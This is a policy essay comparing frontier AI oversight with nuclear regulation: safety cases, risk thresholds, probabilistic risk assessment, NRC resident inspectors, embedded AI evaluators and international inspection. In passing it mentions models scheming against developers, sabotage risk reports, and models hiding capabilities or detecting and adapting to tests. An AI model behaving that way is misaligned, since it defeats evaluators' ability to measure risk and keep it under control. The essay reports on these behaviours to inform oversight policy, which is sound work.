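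In a related proposal, *Affirmative safety* (2024), Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues would require a developer of high-risk AI to show that its activities keep particular risks below thresholds that a regulator, not the company, has set. The evidence would cover the model's behavior, internal workings and training, as well as the company's information security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. The organizational evidence matters because a monitoring system is of little use if nobody responds to its alerts.

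Developers have begun to write documents of this kind. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind tested models for the abilities they would need to scheme against their developers undetected, and used the results to argue that the models could not yet do so. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its interests. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR reviewed the reasoning. Anthropic published another report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026. Outsiders can challenge the argument in these reports, which they cannot do with a bare list of test scores. But Anthropic described the risk in words instead of estimating a probability, and no regulator had told it how much risk was acceptable.

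Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer must argue instead that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not use the ability to do harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

Critics in older industries, too, say that safety cases create false confidence. Most practitioners consider them effective, according to Buhl and colleagues, but there is little empirical evidence either way. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) add that a developer can make its case easier by defining the scope so narrowly that it excludes difficult risks, and that one false claim can invalidate the whole argument.

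Formal compliance can hide safety problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan before the Fukushima accident, despite procedures that looked sound. The paper still argues that safety cases can transfer from nuclear power to AI, because researchers have become better at cataloguing AI's risks. For AI used inside nuclear facilities, however, Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, expect traditional safety cases to have trouble providing the certainty that the industry demands.

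### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A regulator that asks whether a model is safe enough has to say how much risk it will accept. Regulators in other industries often set a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, a principle common in British safety regulation requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

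AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds instead. These specify an ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, and require the company to add safeguards once a model has it. Abilities are easier to measure than risks, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it, and how well society has prepared. A threshold that ignores likelihood may be too strict, and companies may unknowingly accept much more risk from one ability than from another.

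Koessler and colleagues would combine the two. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then estimate the level of ability at which the risk would be too high. That level would be the capability threshold, and decisions would depend mainly on it. Setting the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limit, but they want companies to start experimenting now.

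This is close to what the NRC does, since it uses its safety goals mainly to judge whether its general rules are strict enough. Making an AI license depend directly on a calculated probability would mean adopting an approach that the NRC's commissioners rejected for reactors in 1990, when they had 15 years of experience with such calculations.

### The missing data

Reactor risk estimates are based on known physics and records of how often parts fail. No two plants are quite alike, but many contain similar pumps and valves, so analysts can pool the records of thousands of parts to calculate the risk of an accident that has never happened. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts in this way. Developers also keep changing their models, and a model may fail in ways that no designer included in the risk analysis.

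Deliberate misuse is a further difficulty. The NRC's 1983 policy left sabotage out of the safety goals because there was no basis for measuring the risk, and the agency dealt with it through security requirements instead. An AI regulator could not set misuse aside so easily, because the risk that people will use frontier models to build weapons or attack computer networks is among the main reasons for regulating them.

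Testing alone cannot show that failures are very rare, so the nuclear industry has to rely on calculation as well as experience. Suppose that failures occur at random at a constant rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The chance of seeing none in *T* reactor-years is *e*<sup>−*T*/10,000</sup>, which falls to 5% only when *T* reaches about 30,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 reactor-years without a failure, which the 94 American reactors would need more than three centuries to accumulate.

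A company that ran a million copies of a model at once would accumulate 30,000 copy-years in 11 days, but the copies would not be independent trials, because they have the same weights and flaws. A million copies answering ordinary questions would also reveal little about what one copy would do for a skilled attacker, or with access it has never had before. Wisakanto and colleagues note that failing to draw out a dangerous ability does not prove that it is absent, and that some models can detect tests and adapt to them.

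### Whether rough estimates help

Defenders reply that early nuclear estimates were rough too. The first comprehensive assessment, the NRC's Reactor Safety Study, appeared in 1975. Three years later a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary but kept using the method. In 1987 the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards acknowledged a "fundamental inability" to calculate risk precisely, but concluded that staff and industry would make more balanced decisions with the estimates than without them.

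The work also exposed weak points, whether or not its estimates of total risk were right. A French study found that under some conditions core damage could be about as likely while a reactor was shut down as at full power, and the NRC then commissioned its own analyses of shutdown. Analysts also used experience to correct their models. The 1975 study gave only cursory treatment to a serious fire that year at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and analysts later developed detailed methods for fires. Later records also showed that experts had overestimated the frequencies of some initiating events.

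This is a good reason to start making estimates for AI, but nuclear analysts could correct their guesses with data, because pumps fail and storms cut power lines every year. AI developers can collect some similar data by counting how often users get past a filter or a monitor misses a planted attack, and a regulator could require them to report the figures. There is no comparable data on models that successfully hide what they can do.

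Wisakanto and colleagues try to adapt the method to these conditions. Assessors trace how a model's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world could each lead to harm in society. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, which might each span a factor of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

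The bands are sensible because a single figure can be very misleading when uncertainty is large. The NRC usually compares the mean of an estimate with its guidelines. In one of its examples, a plant's core damage frequency has a 90% chance of being between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per year. The median is 1 in 100,000 and the mean is 2.7 in 100,000, well within the benchmark. If the analysts could narrow the range only to between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000, a distribution of the same form would have the same median, but its mean would be about 50 in 100,000, five times the benchmark. The plant would fail only because the analysts knew less about it. Estimates for AI are likely to be at least that uncertain, so their means would depend almost entirely on how the assessor imagined the worst cases. Bands make this problem visible but don't solve it, and they are better suited to deciding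 which danger to work on first than who gets a license.

In the October 2024 TIME article *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that AI labs invoke dangers on a nuclear scale while resisting the kind of assessment that nuclear operators must go through. The charge of inconsistency is hard to answer, because a company that tells legislators its product could cause a catastrophe is badly placed to complain that a thorough safety assessment would be a burden.

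The argument does not supply the missing data, and a lab could sincerely believe that the danger is great and that nobody can measure it. But regulators licensed reactors for years before anyone could calculate the risk. The Atomic Energy Commission assumed that certain severe accidents would happen, estimated the consequences pessimistically, and relied on several layers of protection, including containment buildings and distance from cities. An AI regulator could similarly assume that a model's filters will fail and require the developer to show how much harm a capable attacker could then do.

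## Inspection and independence, at home and internationally

A safety analysis describes how a plant should work. The NRC keeps inspectors on site to check that the plant still matches that description. How the agency acts on their findings depends partly on its independence from the industry and the White House.

### Resident inspectors

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. These federal employees work there full time, and specialists from regional offices join them to inspect areas such as fire protection. The agency moves residents to another site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect, and it bars them from owning shares in nuclear companies.

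The plant's owner must give the resident inspectors an office and the same immediate access to the plant as a regular employee. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors watch tests, visit the control room, and read maintenance records and workers' reports of problems. They can check only a sample of the plant's activities.

Inspectors grade most of their findings by color. Where the agency can calculate the effect on core damage frequency, the grades are these:

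| Color | Added core damage frequency per year | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in a million | The owner fixes the problem |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader extra inspection |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A long team inspection of the whole plant |

The color determines how closely the NRC watches the plant, and usually there is no fine. The agency reserves fines mainly for deliberate violations, misleading or obstructing inspectors, and violations that cause actual harm. The maximum is roughly $370,000 per violation per day. A large reactor produces about $1 million worth of electricity in a day, so owners have more to fear from a shutdown than from a fine. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators were sleeping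 on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years.

### The corroded lid at Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of certain reactors to check for cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor lid. It wanted the most vulnerable plants checked by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then dropped it and accepted a compromise date in mid-February.

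When workers finally inspected the lid, they found that boric acid leaking from a cracked tube had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency cooling systems to prevent core damage.

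The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The staff had also, in effect, demanded proof that the plant was unsafe, when the rules required reasonable assurance that it was safe. A separate NRC task force found that the agency had failed to put together what it already knew. For example, inspectors knew that rust had been clogging air filters inside the containment building for years, but they did not connect it to the lid.

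The NRC rated the failure red and in 2005 proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever. FirstEnergy paid another $28 million in 2006 to settle a criminal case over false statements to the agency. The inspectors had all the access they needed, so an AI law that only guaranteed access would not prevent a similar failure. The law would also have to specify who bears the burden of proof when an inspector is suspicious and halting operations would be expensive.

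### Inspectors inside AI companies

The closest equivalent in AI to a resident inspector is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside a company. Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would admit a team of such evaluators. The next month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access", which is close to the standard in the nuclear rules. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six people and that the company could not veto their findings.

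Anthropic can, however, remove confidential information. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore couldn't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. The NRC also withholds security details and trade secrets, but it publishes most of its inspection reports.

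METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. The lack of authority seems the most serious problem, because METR could hire more people and move to another office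 but would still depend on Anthropic's permission.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It admitted METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each to work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Using four assessors makes OpenAI less dependent on one group's judgment, though it chose all four.

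The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to this kind of selection and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk.

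The draft SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators instead. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released the text on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release and before internal use, so the bill would cover models that a company never sells. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three in Congress. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also require human oversight and limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Jacobs's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)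 also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short, unsigned policy paper from November 2026, borrows more openly from nuclear regulation. It proposes that federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. Teams of federal examiners, modeled on those at large banks and nuclear plants, would work inside the leading companies with full access to facilities and models. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or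 business decisions. The paper does not explain what an examiner could do if a company refused to fix a problem, and it gives nobody the power to block a release.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | Same as an employee, by law | Most reports public | The agency can order a shutdown |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, by agreement | No veto, but redactions | None |
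| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreed scope for each | Redactions and requests for delay | None |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Sponsors promise more transparency | Commerce secretary can block release |
| November 2026 framework | Full access to facilities and models | Not addressed | None stated |

Government evaluators would be harder for a company to dismiss, but they might be less independent of politicians. For example, staff at the Commerce Department's testing center, which would gain new powers under the SAFE AI Act, have already been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center as tiny, with no permanent leader, and noted that it had stopped publishing its research.

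### The NRC's independence since 2025

Nuclear companies pay for most of the NRC's budget, but this gives them little control over the agency. Owners pay hourly charges for reviews and inspections, plus an annual fee of more than $5 million per power reactor toward general work such as research and rulemaking. Congress decides how much the NRC may spend. An owner cannot choose a friendlier inspector or refuse to pay after a bad report, and must pay for the extra inspection hours if a plant has serious findings. A similar levy on AI developers could fund evaluators that the developers did not choose.

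Funding an agency through fees does not protect it from the president. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit important rules to the White House for review and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. In the May 2025 order that set the new licensing deadlines, he also told the NRC to reorganize with help from the administration's cost-cutting team and asked it to reconsider its assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer.

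In June Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving a reason. The law that created the NRC allows the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said the firing was illegal. The Supreme Court has since sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a fired member of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members had similar protection. Sunstein doubts that Congress could make an AI commission independent of the president because of rulings like this, though Congress could still set fixed terms and reserve seats for both parties.

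The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says that AI's demand for electricity is weakening nuclear safety. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue that the government is using a supposed AI race to justify rushed reviews, looser radiation standards and political control of the regulator. The May order supports part of this argument by listing AI among the industries that new reactors should power.

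Reformers reply that the NRC had become too cautious long before the AI boom. An agency that is blamed for accidents but not for plants that never get built has little reason to accept even a small risk. Fewer reactors can also mean more deaths from pollution, as Reason magazine argued. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power about 0.03. Both parties accepted a version of this argument in 2024, when Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to carry out its mission without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power.

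The reformers have a good case for changing the NRC's goals, but that does not justify letting the White House fire commissioners at will. Congress changed the goals in 2024 without giving the White House that power. It is too early to tell whether the newer changes have made reactors less safe, because serious accidents are so rare that the effect could take decades to appear. Public trust could suffer much sooner if people believe that inspectors or commissioners will lose their jobs over a costly finding.

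### Who would capture an AI regulator?

Amodei's November 2026 plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". In October 2025, Sacks had similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that hurt startups.

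In the plan's defense, it is aimed at frontier labs, so most startups would never come under it, and it would let the government stop Anthropic's own work. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for that. But the plan could still help the leading company keep its lead if every lab has to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Sacks's suspicion is therefore reasonable, and it is a reason to write the rules carefully, but it is weak evidence that the danger is invented.

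Anthropic has also faced the opposite accusation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticized a draft that the company circulated in Congress before Amodei published the November plan. Hashim thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and put business interests ahead of safety. The draft would arguably have made a dangerous release even harder to prevent. Companies can benefit from weak rules as well as from burdensome ones, so the text of a bill matters more than whether a company supports regulation.

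In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded oversight body. The NRC also depends on industry money, so this funding need not disqualify the proposed body. It matters more who sets the budget, who appoints the staff, and whether anyone can overrule them.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that works alongside the NRC. It sends teams of experienced operators to inspect plants and gives each plant a confidential grade, which can affect the owner's insurance costs. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credited the institute with substantial improvements in safety, but found that it relied on the threat of NRC action when a utility would not cooperate. An AI body like the one Hassabis proposed would probably also need the backing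 of a government regulator.

### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority for the most advanced AI, "something like an IAEA". It would require audits, inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how companies deployed them.

The IAEA has much less power over safety than the NRC. It does not license reactors, its safety standards are mostly advisory, and its experts review a plant's safety only when the government invites them. Its inspectors do have binding rights to check nuclear material, but only under agreements that states have accepted. If a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA can report it to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. The United States and China, which lead in AI, are among the five recognized nuclear powers and accept inspections only voluntarily.

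Critics add that software is harder to track than uranium, because anyone who has a model can copy it in minutes. Mauricio Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), argues that inspectors could monitor the chips instead. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialized chips, which few factories can make. Governments could track the chips and check how their owners use them, although Baker thinks the methods need years of preparation. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also hold that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. Baker's approach suits large training runs best. It would do little about a stolen model that runs on a modest number of chips and, like a computing threshold, would catch less as algorithms improve.

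On November 23, 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Governments have not yet agreed on an inspectorate or on what it could inspect. The IAEA was founded in July 1957, more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953.
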